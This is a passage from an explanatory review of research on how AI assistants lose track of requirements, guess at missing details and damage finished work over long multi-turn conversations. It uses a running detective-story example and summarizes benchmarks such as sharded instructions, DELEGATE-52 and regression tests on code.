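The difference between the 49.7% and the 63% from WildChat therefore doesn't show that assistants have improved. The studies count different events, cover different assistants, years and users, and gave their annotating models different instructions. The difference doesn't measure unnoticed failures either, because the instructions for finding friction also cover incorrect outputs, which a user may or may not have noticed.

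Shao and colleagues divide the conversations with friction by its source:

- **Both sides, 42.0%.** The user leaves something out and the model misinterprets the request.
- **The model, 38.6%.** The main causes are limits on what it can do (28.5%) and invented information (8.3%).
- **The user, 19.4%.** Almost all of this comes from underspecified requests (18.8%).

Underspecified requests play a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction. How much of that is the user's fault is debatable. If a user asks for "an ending" to a murder mystery and the assistant writes one without asking who the murderer is, an annotator could reasonably blame either of them.

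### Productive friction and successful repairs

The study calls friction productive when it leads to clarification, refinement, learning or a better result. In one of its examples, from WildChat, a user asked ChatGPT for a comic video script about "the NK". ChatGPT wrote about North Korea, the user explained that NK meant the Night King from *Game of Thrones*, and the next script was on the right subject.

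Productive friction was common in demanding work without a fixed routine. A third of the topics, including software debugging, brand design and music, had both frequent friction and a high rate of productive outcomes. These topics accounted for 40.8% of the tasks with serious consequences. Shao and colleagues compare this to human teams, where disagreement about the substance of the work can improve the result. But "productive" only means that the partners made progress after the difficulty, so the label covers both avoidable delays and useful disagreements. The Night King's fan would have been better off with the right script the first time, whereas a writer who argues with the assistant about the murderer's motive may end up with a better one.

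In 78.7% of conversations with friction, users took active steps to resolve it. About half repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting the assistant or supplying missing material, and 22.3% reformulated the request. The responses differed in how often they led to a productive outcome:

| User's response | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenging the assistant's reasoning | 81.5% |
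| Asking for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Correcting a factual error | 76.8% |
| Disambiguating, such as asking clarifying questions (all forms) | 67.1% |
| Repairing directly (all forms) | 61.8% |

Reformulating worked less well, with unproductive outcomes in 19.8% of cases when users reworded a request and 40.4% when they reformulated after removing an image. This suggests that correcting the detail ("the narrator is left-handed, so fix the revolver scene") is a better repair than asking for the scene again in other words. The figures don't prove this, because users choose a response to suit the problem. Someone who corrects a fact already knows the right answer, while someone who has removed an image may be asking for something the assistant can't do.

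These rates also apply only to problems that came up in the conversation. The earlier estimate for the 20-turn story, with its 2% chance of failure per turn, assumes that users notice half of the failures, which matches the longer WildChat conversations. Replacing its 80% repair rate with 62% raises the chance that at least one failure survives from about 21% to about 24%. This is only a rough guide because the inputs come from different users and assistants. If half of the failures still went unnoticed, repairing all the others would only lower the chance to about 18%.

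### Models as annotators

Both studies rely on language models' judgments, with little human checking. For the first version of their paper, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations alongside the model's analysis, which makes it easy to agree with the model. They found its annotations good and noted that it often caught problems they would have missed. The later version reports a kappa of 0.84 for classifying failures when annotators worked from the signals alone, but only 0.62 when they worked from the conversation alone. The higher figure therefore partly reflects agreement on how to interpret a shared list of signals.

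Shao and colleagues checked each kind of label on ten WildChat conversations. The model's labels initially matched human ones 56% of the time, and the team then revised the instructions until all the labels matched. Because the team tuned and checked the instructions on the same ten conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence that the labels would be accurate on new ones. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of about 26%. The team couldn't check any labels against the Claude.ai conversations.

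Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Potts and Sudhof work at Bigspin AI, a monitoring company that benefits if builders believe most failures escape ordinary monitoring. Anthropic supplied the data for the other study and ran the analysis on its own product, after removing the conversations that broke its usage policies (under 5% of the total). The Stanford researchers state that the conclusions are theirs alone. None of this shows that either result is wrong, but independent teams should repeat the work on other products. For now, there is good evidence that many failures pass without comment, but only weak evidence for the exact percentages.

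### Monitoring in use

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method at OpenAI in which models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse, assess whether ChatGPT caused the change, and group the problems they find. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user reported losing all their data.

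This method depends on the user reacting, even subtly, so it misses errors the user hasn't noticed, such as the revolver in the wrong hand. Reading only the assistant's output also misses some failures, as the macro example shows. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared pairs of revised answers in which only the one written with the user's feedback had fixed the problem. On real conversations, a model judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of pairs from one model and 54% from another. These percentages are rough because the same judge model had also decided which answers were fixed, and its decisions on real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

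A builder should therefore use reactions as extra evidence without depending on them. The following procedure does that:

1. **Sample at random.** Choose whole conversations regardless of ratings or complaints, from users whose settings allow it. Sample long and short ones separately, or single questions will crowd out the collaborations. Set automated traffic aside as well. The newer edition of WildChat contains an estimated 200,000 conversations that apparently came from one bot in group chats for the game Blockman Go.
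2. **List the requirements.** Have a model record each requirement and the turn in which the user set, changed or dropped it. For the detective story, the list would start with the requirements from turns 3, 5 and 9.
3. **Check every draft against the list.** Ask the model to quote the passage that breaks a requirement. Ordinary software can compare the finished paragraph character by character.
4. **Look for other failures.** Use at least two models from different developers to flag missed goals, false statements and over-delivery. Record separately whether the user reacted, so that the invisible share can be calculated.
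5. **Have people read flagged and unflagged conversations without seeing the models' verdicts.** Suppose the models flag 200 of 1,000 conversations. If readers confirm 90% of a sample of these and find failures in 5% of a sample of the other 800, the estimated total is 180 + 40 = 220 failed conversations, of which the models missed 18%. The second sample must be large enough, since finding no failures in 60 unflagged conversations shows only that the rate among them is probably below 5%.
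6. **Search the remaining conversations for reactions.** Corrections, repeated requests and worsening mood can reveal failures that the models missed. Keep these cases out of the estimated failure rate, because they don't come from a random sample.
7. **Repeat the process whenever the assistant changes.** Keep the sampling method, instructions and annotating models the same, so that a change in the failure rate reflects the assistant. Turn each confirmed failure into a test conversation.

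## Guessing missing requirements and failing to recover

Users often leave out details that an assistant needs, and language models usually guess instead of asking. Wrong guesses matter mainly because the model often keeps relying on them after the user supplies the missing details.

In the detective story, the failure could develop over the first six turns:

1. **An underspecified request.** In turn 1, the user asks for the first chapter of a detective story whose narrator has a sister. The request doesn't mention when the sister should appear.
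2. **A silent assumption.** The assistant puts the sister in chapter one without pointing out that the user never asked for this.
3. **A premature full answer.** Turn 2 is a complete chapter in which the sister finds the body, so much of the plot now depends on the guess.
4. **Later answers built on the guess.** In turn 3 the user makes the narrator left-handed, and turn 4 repeats the chapter with that change. In turn 5 the user rules out the sister before chapter three. The assistant deletes her name in turn 6, but an unnamed woman with the narrator's spare key still finds the body.

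If the user had put all of this in one message, the assistant would probably have written a chapter without the sister. The main experiment on this failure compares those two situations.

### Splitting instructions into pieces

Laban and Hayashi took single-message instructions from existing tests and split each into smaller pieces, which they call shards. In one example, the model must work out how long Jay needs to stockpile 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the opponent, the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. They used GPT-4o to propose the splits, then checked and edited them by hand.

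They then compared three conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message |
| Sharded | The overall goal first, then at most one more piece per message |

The concatenated condition is a control. If splitting had lost information or made the wording confusing, scores would fall there too.

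The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about 20 documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions. In most sharded conversations, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose whichever piece best fitted the conversation and reworded it slightly, so an assistant that asked about melting snowballs would normally get the piece about melting next. The conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or the user had no pieces left. Each of the 15 models attempted every instruction ten times in each condition.

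Scores in the sharded condition were 39% lower on average than in the full condition, and every model did worse on every task. As noted earlier, models kept about 95% of their score when they got the pieces as a list, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two most capable models in the experiment, show how much the loss varied by task:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
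|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The last two tasks use graded scores instead of right or wrong, so their rows are comparable only across conditions.

Revealing one small fact at a time may seem unfair to the assistant, so Laban and Hayashi also varied how much each message revealed. They split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two turns were enough to cause the problem. GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with two. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the number of pieces matters little after that. This fits the results for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o's gap kept growing and reached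 71 points with eight pieces. These instructions were also more complex than most in the main experiment, which had three to five pieces, so the assistants might handle simpler requests better over two turns.

### Good runs and bad runs

Because the 39% is an average, it doesn't show whether the models lost ability or consistency. Aptitude (the 90th percentile of repeated runs) and unreliability (the gap between the 90th and the 10th) separate the two. Suppose a model attempts one task ten times in each condition, with these scores:

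| Condition | Scores from lowest to highest | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85, 85, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95, 95, 100, 100 | 93 | 100 | 15 |
| Sharded | 20, 20, 35, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 90 | 59 | 90 | 70 |

With ten scores, the 90th percentile lies between the two highest and the 10th between the two lowest. The two scores in each pair are equal here, so each percentile is that score. The average falls by 37% but aptitude falls by only 10%, so the model can still do the task nearly as well as before, but does so much less often.

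In the actual results, aptitude fell only 16%, while unreliability rose 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. The more capable models were also more reliable in the full condition, but all 15 models were about equally unreliable in the sharded condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability, for example, rose from 13 to 50.

Some of that spread comes from the simulated user. Every run in the full condition starts from identical text, but the user in the sharded condition may word and order the pieces differently each time. The 112% therefore overstates how much the models' own randomness grew. This hardly matters to a writer, because real users also vary in how they word and order their requests. Two writers who want the same chapter may get very different results, and neither can tell from the assistant's first reply whether the conversation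 will go well.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and Hayashi searched the conversations for model habits that went with low scores, and the clearest was answering too early. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The other four tasks couldn't be compared this way because models usually attempted an answer in the first turn.

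Models also seemed to rely too much on their own previous answers. In three of the four tasks where Laban and Hayashi measured length, each new attempt tended to be longer than the last. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those from the full condition. This suggests that models edit an old answer when they should replace it, as the assistant did when it turned the sister into an unnamed woman with a key.

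In the summarizing task, models drew unevenly on different turns. The user supplied new documents in each message, so the citations showed which messages the model had used. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for turns 2 and 3. Documents from the first turn were also cited more often than those from the middle. The effect was weaker in more capable models. This pattern can matter in a task like a 20-turn story, where most requirements arrive in the middle.

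The last suspected cause is the length of the model's replies. On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. Laban and Hayashi suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for. The two reasoning models in the experiment, which generate extra text to work through a problem before answering, wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did, which could explain why they performed no better.

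All four findings are correlations. A model might write at length because it is already confused, or hold back an answer because the problem makes it obvious that information is missing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested models' reliance on their previous answers more directly. In finished sharded conversations, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

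Removing the old replies raised scores by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average, about a seventh of the typical loss from sharding. It raised scores on software commands by 22.3 points but lowered them on programming by 13.3, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code. Across the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 303 of 595 failed conversations became successful and 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of those reversals would have happened without any edit, because models rarely give exactly the same answer twice. But in a check on 40 failed or weakened conversations with one model, removing the old replies helped far more than generating the answer again.

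Li and colleagues also blanked out one model reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse because it received the task in pieces. In 64% of these conversations, at least one edit improved the result, although most single edits changed nothing. Early replies were only slightly more harmful than late ones. So a model's own replies do mislead it, but deleting them all does not fix the problem, and no simple rule identifies the harmful ones.

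Two other papers explain the problem more generally, and both explanations are compatible with all four habits. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close that gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) point out that the same model succeeds when it gets the same information in one message, so it must have the ability but fail to use it.

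### Results from 2026

The closest thing to a repeat of the experiment on newer models is the study by Li and colleagues, which used 627 instructions from the same test. All five of its models still did worse when the information came in pieces:

| Model | Points lost out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

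GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment but 9 points fewer in the newer study, which set the temperature to 0 and scored only the final answer. That 9-point difference is as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the table, so comparing a new model's score with the old 39% would be misleading. The comparison within the table is fairer, and there GPT-5.6 Luna's loss is nearly 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 had the best scores on full instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on complete requests doesn't show how well it will handle incomplete ones.

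Laban has also tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The new figure is reportedly measured against concatenated instructions, while the old one was measured against full instructions. Against the concatenated baseline, the old drop was about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

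*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the loss beyond Laban and Hayashi's six tasks, in question answering, both when models answered from memory and when they could look up documents. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the follow-ups were different requests from the opening ones, and the model judge had no access to evidence from earlier in the conversation, so the 6-point fall may have little to do with getting lost.

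In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected real exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer patients' questions. They put the patients' questions to five models in order and had GPT-4o compare the replies with the physicians' answers. All five models did worse on later questions. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.3 to 47.3. GPT-5 was also more likely to be wrong immediately after a wrong answer (38.6%) than after a fully correct one (6.3%).

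Most of the decline seems to come from follow-up questions being harder than opening ones, rather than from models being misled by their own mistakes. Munnangi and Savage tested this by replacing the models' earlier replies with the physicians' answers, which should have prevented the decline if bad replies had caused it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved significantly, by 3.6 points, while GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50.0. The clustering may mean only that some patients ask harder questions than others. The control isn't perfect, since the physicians averaged 62 words per answer and GPT-5 averaged 386, so the swap also removed explanations that the model could have used.

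A builder who sees quality fall during long conversations should therefore check whether the requests got harder. The best way to check is to give the model the same information in one message, as Laban and Hayashi did.

None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. Newer models seem to lose less than older ones, but the evidence so far gives no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

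### Does the same thing happen in creative work?

Software can score the answers to all six of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, and the researchers leave open whether models also get lost in creative writing. The losses there could plausibly be smaller or larger.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that wrong guesses do in collaborative writing, for two reasons. A wrong guess about Jay's snowballs is always an error, but a writer can sometimes make use of one, as happened with Furble. The simulated user also moves on to the next piece of information after a wrong answer, whereas a real writer might object that the sister shouldn't be there at all.

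In other respects the simulation is easier for the assistant than real use. The simulated user never digresses or changes its mind, and always supplies every necessary detail before the end. Real people digress, change their minds and leave details out. In a study by Chang and colleagues that Laban and Hayashi cite, people who had a complete instruction in front of them and had to convey it through a chat passed on all of it only 34% of the time. Laban and Hayashi also score generously, giving the assistant credit for its best answer in the conversation and ending the conversation as soon as an answer is correct. When people write a story with an assistant, they continue after a good draft, so the assistant has more chances to spoil it.

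In a seventh task, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the assistant translated everything so far. GPT-4o did no worse this way than when it got the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what is already there, while each new fact about the snowballs changes the whole answer. This hints that creative work is most at risk where a new requirement changes what has already been written.

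Stories involve both kinds of request. "Write the next chapter" mostly extends the work, like the translation, while "The sister knew all along" changes the meaning of what is already written. If the pattern carries over to stories, assistants should handle the first kind better than the second. Writers who work out the plot as they go will make many requests of the second kind.

Assistants very likely guess missing requirements, draft early and then correct their mistakes incompletely in creative work too, because this sequence doesn't depend on the task having a single right answer. The 39% figure shouldn't be applied to creative work, though. A builder who needs a figure for stories can repeat the comparison by giving an assistant the same requirements once all together and once over several turns, then scoring only whether each chapter meets them.

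### When to ask and when to guess

An assistant that lacks a detail has more choices than asking or guessing. Laban and Hayashi classify replies with a scheme adapted from work by Herlihy and colleagues. Suppose the user writes "Now write the ending" without having decided who the murderer is:

| Type of reply | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Answer attempt | Writes an ending in which the widow did it |
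| Clarification | Asks who the murderer is |
| Interrogation | Asks about the murderer, the motive, the weapon and the final scene all at once |
| Hedging | Sketches one ending with the widow as murderer and one with the ferryman |
| Discussion | Describes what the ending has to resolve, without writing it or asking anything |
| Refusal | Replies that it can't write an ending without more information |

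Models strongly favor answering over asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) gave models ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and 80% to 95% of the replies contained only an answer, with no question or refusal. Claude models asked most often. The paper finds that models can recognize ambiguity but rarely act on it. Adding relevant background passages made them ask even less, which is a bad sign for long collaborations, which always have plenty of background. When Laban and Hayashi warned models that the conversation would probably be underspecified, scores rose by only about 1%.

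In linguistics, common ground is what the partners in a conversation both know and accept, and grounding is the work of establishing it. People do this constantly by asking follow-up questions, confirming what they have understood and pointing out misunderstandings. Laban and Hayashi report that a 2025 study of grounding in conversation logs by Shaikh and colleagues found humans were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. A model that skips grounding acts as if the common ground were already there. In turn 2 of the detective story, the assistant treats the sister's presence in chapter one as agreed, though the user doesn't yet know there was anything to agree on.

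Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily help. In *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) had people plan city outings, book flights for a group and match reviewers to papers, with either a human partner or GPT-3. Human pairs reached about 90% of the best possible score in two of the tasks and nearly 100% in the third. People working with GPT-3 had longer conversations and made worse decisions. GPT-3's questions tended to be general, such as "Do you have any other preferences?", while human assistants asked questions that ruled out options. That difference still matters, although GPT-3 is long obsolete. GPT-3 also agreed to one plan and then proposed another, so even an explicit agreement didn't reliably become common ground.

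Lin and colleagues also express the trade-off mathematically. The partners should choose messages and a decision that maximize

R(decision) − Σ C(message)

where R is the value of the final decision and C is the cost of each message in time or effort. A question is worth asking if it is likely to improve the decision by more than the effort of answering it.

A rough calculation shows when an assistant should ask about a missing story detail instead of guessing. Suppose answering a question takes the user one turn. A wrong guess takes two turns to fix if the user notices it immediately, and ten if they notice it only after other chapters depend on it. If users notice half of the wrong guesses immediately, the average wrong guess takes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 turns to fix. Asking then takes fewer turns on average whenever the guess has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. With four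 equally likely suspects, the chance of picking the wrong murderer is 75%, so the assistant should ask. It can choose the color of the ferry without asking, because few users would object to any color.

The assistant can also guess and say so. If it adds a line such as "I've made the widow the murderer", the user might notice 95% of wrong guesses immediately. The average number of turns lost to a wrong guess then falls to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4, and asking is better only if the guess is more than about 42% likely to be wrong. These numbers are invented, but across a wide range of values, a one-sentence statement of the assumption makes many questions unnecessary. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since the wrong draft can still influence later ones.

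Sometimes asking fails because the user doesn't know the answer. A mystery writer may not know who the murderer is until a draft makes one suspect seem obvious. In their outing task, Lin and colleagues showed users a score for each proposed itinerary, reasoning that people often know how they feel about a plan even when they can't list their preferences. In such cases, the assistant should offer a short guess for the user to respond to. For example, it could describe each possible ending in two sentences, so the user can choose a murderer before it writes a chapter that depends on the choice.

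An assistant can also wait too long to answer. Chen and colleagues trained models to wait for missing information, and after the first stage of training the models tended to delay answering even when they had everything they needed. A writer who asks for six lines and gets a third question in a row will probably give up on the assistant and write them alone.

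## Losing or damaging finished work

By turn 14, the detective story has several chapters, an approved opening paragraph and a number of settled facts. From then on, any reply can damage something that was already right. This can happen in four ways:

- **Forgetting an agreed fact.** In turn 14 the narrator fires the revolver with the right hand, although the user made the narrator left-handed in turn 3.
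- **Contradicting the existing text.** In chapter one the last ferry leaves at ten, but in chapter four a suspect boards one at midnight. The user never set a requirement about the timetable, so a list of requirements wouldn't catch this.
- **Changing what nobody asked to change.** In turn 15 the user asks for a new name for the ferry. The assistant regenerates all of chapter one to insert it, and the opening paragraph comes back with a different last sentence.
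- **Breaking earlier work while meeting a new request.** In turn 17 the user asks for a stronger alibi for the widow, who is the murderer. The assistant writes one that covers the whole night, so she can no longer have committed the murder.

The last two failures have different remedies. Replacing only the ferry's name would have left the opening paragraph intact, but more precise editing wouldn't have prevented the plot problem, because the user asked for the new alibi that caused it.

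### Measuring damage by undoing edits

DELEGATE-52 is the largest experiment on damage to existing documents. Microsoft researchers tested 19 models on real documents from 52 domains, including Python programs, accounting ledgers, recipes, sheet music and fiction (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, April 2026).

To check an edited document, a tester normally needs a correct version to compare it with. DELEGATE-52 avoids this need with pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model does both steps correctly, the result matches the original, so software can compare the two without a correct version of the separate files.

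Each pair is a round trip of two interactions, and the main experiment chains ten of them. The reconstruction score after k interactions is:

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝₖ⸝₂)

Here, s is the original document, ŝₖ⸝₂ is the version that exists after k/2 round trips, and sim measures how similar they are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Each domain has its own way of computing sim. For recipes, the ingredients and steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%.

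Suppose a recipe has five ingredients, four steps and two tips. The model divides it into one file for each of two cooks, then merges the files. The merged recipe calls for 800 g of butter instead of 200 g and has lost a tip. If each part's score is simply the share of its items that are still correct, then:

RS@2 = 0.4 × 4/5 + 0.4 × 4/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.82

The benchmark's scoring is more detailed but follows the same principle. The next round trip starts from the damaged recipe. RS@4 compares the result with the original again, so the extra butter keeps lowering the score unless a later step happens to correct it.

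### Results after 20 interactions

Every model damaged the documents. This table gives the scores of six of them, multiplied by 100:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

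The three best models' scores dropped by about 25% on average, and the average drop across all 19 models was about 50%. The scores are weighted, so these percentages aren't the share of words that were wrong. One wrong quantity can lower a recipe's score a lot, while reordering the ingredient list doesn't lower it at all.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in only 11 of 52 domains. Models tended to do better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on prose, although the effect was modest.

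Four GPT models lost about 6 more points on average when they had basic tools for reading and writing files and running Python code. GPT 5.4 lost 3 more points with the tools than without them.

The type of damage also changed as models improved. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss among the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The rest of the Claude models' loss came from content that was present but wrong. An altered clue in a chapter of the right length is much easier for a user to miss than a chapter that has become shorter.

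### Why short tests mislead

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions. If every round trip had preserved the same share of the score as the first, they would have scored about 41 and 39 after 20 interactions, but they scored 48 and 64. A short test separates strong models from weak ones, and the top three models after two interactions were also the top three after 20. But it can't reliably rank models with similar scores or predict how much of a document will remain intact.

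Most of the damage comes from rare, severe failures. Laban and colleagues found that round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for at least 80% of each model's total loss. GPT 5.4 had such a failure in 13.9% of first round trips, but 55.2% of its runs had at least one by the end. A test with a single round trip would therefore miss most of the runs that eventually have a severe failure.

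Different edits also cause different errors. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 87.1 after repeating the same pair of instructions ten times, but 66.9 after making a variety of edits to the same documents. A tester who repeats one request will therefore underestimate the damage in a real project, where the user asks for a new name, then a new chapter order, then a timeline.

Finally, some difficulties hardly matter at first but grow over time. Removing irrelevant files from the context window raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 after 20. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. The largest documents in that comparison had about 10,000 tokens, while a 40-page story has about 16,000, going by Anthropic's estimate.

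The damage continues after 20 interactions. In a longer test, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100, although the losses slowed down.

### Code that stops working

In programming, a regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) tested for regressions in eight-turn conversations, each based on one of 542 small Python tasks. The model first wrote a function. In later turns, the researchers asked it to add features such as input checks, support for numbers written as text, and logging, while preserving what already worked. After every turn, they reran the original function's tests.

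Across six models, 40% to 73% of the tasks passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. The average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4% for GPT-4o and from 76.1% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. Even among tasks where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had passed every test in the first turn, nearly half no longer did by the eighth, though only 2% to 3% failed completely.

Forgetting explains only part of this. For five of the six models, the biggest drop came in turn 2 or 3, when the conversation was still short. Four of the researchers also classified 384 failures by cause, attributing 55.7% to a conflict between the new code and earlier requirements and only 21.1% to lost context. The most common conflict was an overly strict check, such as one that rejects an empty list the function used to accept. The widow's alibi is the same kind of failure, since the assistant may remember the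 murder and still not work out how the alibi affects it.

The study ran each conversation only once with each model, so some of the declines may be due to chance, though chance alone wouldn't lower the average for all six models. The study also probably misses some regressions, because its tests cover only the original function. A model could delete the logging it added in turn 7 and still get a perfect score in turn 8.

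Ma and colleagues also tried rejecting any version that passed fewer tests than the previous one and letting the model retry once from the last good version. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate from 75.8% to 87.9%. Part of the gain comes from using the same tests both to reject versions and to calculate the final score. Repeating the earlier requirements before each turn didn't consistently help every model.

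### Websites that lose features

*FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures how much earlier work survives when a model builds a website over ten turns. The benchmark has 100 conversations and 3,676 checks, such as whether every comment has a "Like" button. A simulated user gives the instructions, and a model that can click through the website runs the checks.

The forgetting rate compares the final website with what worked when the model first built it:

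forgetting rate = 1 − (earlier checks that pass at the end) / (earlier checks that passed in their own turn)

The earlier checks are those from the first nine turns. If 30 of them passed in the turn that introduced them and 24 pass at the end, the forgetting rate is 1 − 24/30 = 20%. This is a net figure, because the 24 can include features that failed at first and were later fixed. If the model broke eight of the 30 working features and fixed two others, the rate would still be 20%, although the model had broken 27% of the features that once worked.

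With written instructions, the rate ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-VL 32B. Models often lost a feature when a later request concerned the same part of the page. For example, a model asked to add a second button to a section might replace the first button instead of placing the new one beside it.

Working over several turns can also help. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.0% of checks over ten turns and 57.2% when it got all the instructions at once, although Claude 4 Sonnet passed 45.5% over ten turns and 77.5% with a single message. Wu and colleagues suggest that some models benefit from taking one step at a time, and that this benefit can outweigh the loss of features along the way. Putting every requirement in one message therefore isn't always safer, even when the user knows them all in advance.

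Reminders helped more in this study than in the coding one. Repeating all the earlier instructions cut GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4% to 6.3%. The rate fell to 0.4% when a model tried out the website, checked it against every past instruction and reported the problems before a rewrite. It was still 16.1% when that model checked only the latest instruction. The two results may be compatible, because a reminder can also help a model notice a conflict before causing it. But reminders alone won't reveal every feature that a new version breaks, so a builder should check the whole result after each change.

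### Contradictions in long stories

None of these experiments measures how often a long story contradicts itself. The coding studies contain no fiction, and DELEGATE-52 scores its fiction with a special method for creative writing. Its figures measure damage from editing, not mistakes in new chapters.

Contradictions should become more common as a story grows, because each new fact could conflict with any earlier one. If each chapter states 50 facts about people, places and times, chapter one contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of facts that could conflict. Chapter five adds another 1,225 pairs within itself, plus 50 × 200 = 10,000 pairs that link its facts to those in the first four chapters, for a total about nine times that of chapter one. The risk won't grow ninefold, because most pairs are unrelated, but the writer and the assistant have far more to keep consistent.

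A builder can apply FronTalk's formula for forgetting to a story by checking whether each requirement is met in the first draft after the user sets it, and again in the final draft. Contradictions need a separate count, for example per 10,000 words, because they can involve details that nobody listed as requirements.

That count is especially difficult in detective stories because suspects lie. If the widow tells the narrator she was at home and chapter six puts her on the ferry, the contradiction may be the solution to the mystery. A checker has to distinguish what the story presents as true from what a character claims, and some cases will need the writer's judgment, which is one more reason to have people review the contradictions a model reports.

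### Do these results apply to ordinary editing?

DELEGATE-52 uses only reversible edits, but many creative requests can't be reversed exactly. For example, no instruction can restore the exact original after "make the quarrel angrier". The benchmark also requires every edit to transform the document substantially, so its results probably overstate the damage from small requests such as renaming the ferry. They are a better guide to large changes, such as turning chapters into a timeline and back.

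In another respect, the benchmark is too lenient. It measures only whether the original came back, not how well the model carried out the edit, so a model that changed nothing would get a perfect score. A model judge checked 12,409 steps and found that models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. But in about one step in six, they had attempted only part of it, which makes the edit easier to undo.

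Each step also ran as a separate session, so the model never saw the original document again. In an ordinary chat, the approved opening paragraph from turn 9 would still be in the context window for the model to copy, but so would all the rejected drafts. Laban and colleagues expect longer conversations to make the damage worse, but they didn't test this. The two coding studies used continuous conversations and still found losses, so separate sessions can't be the whole explanation.

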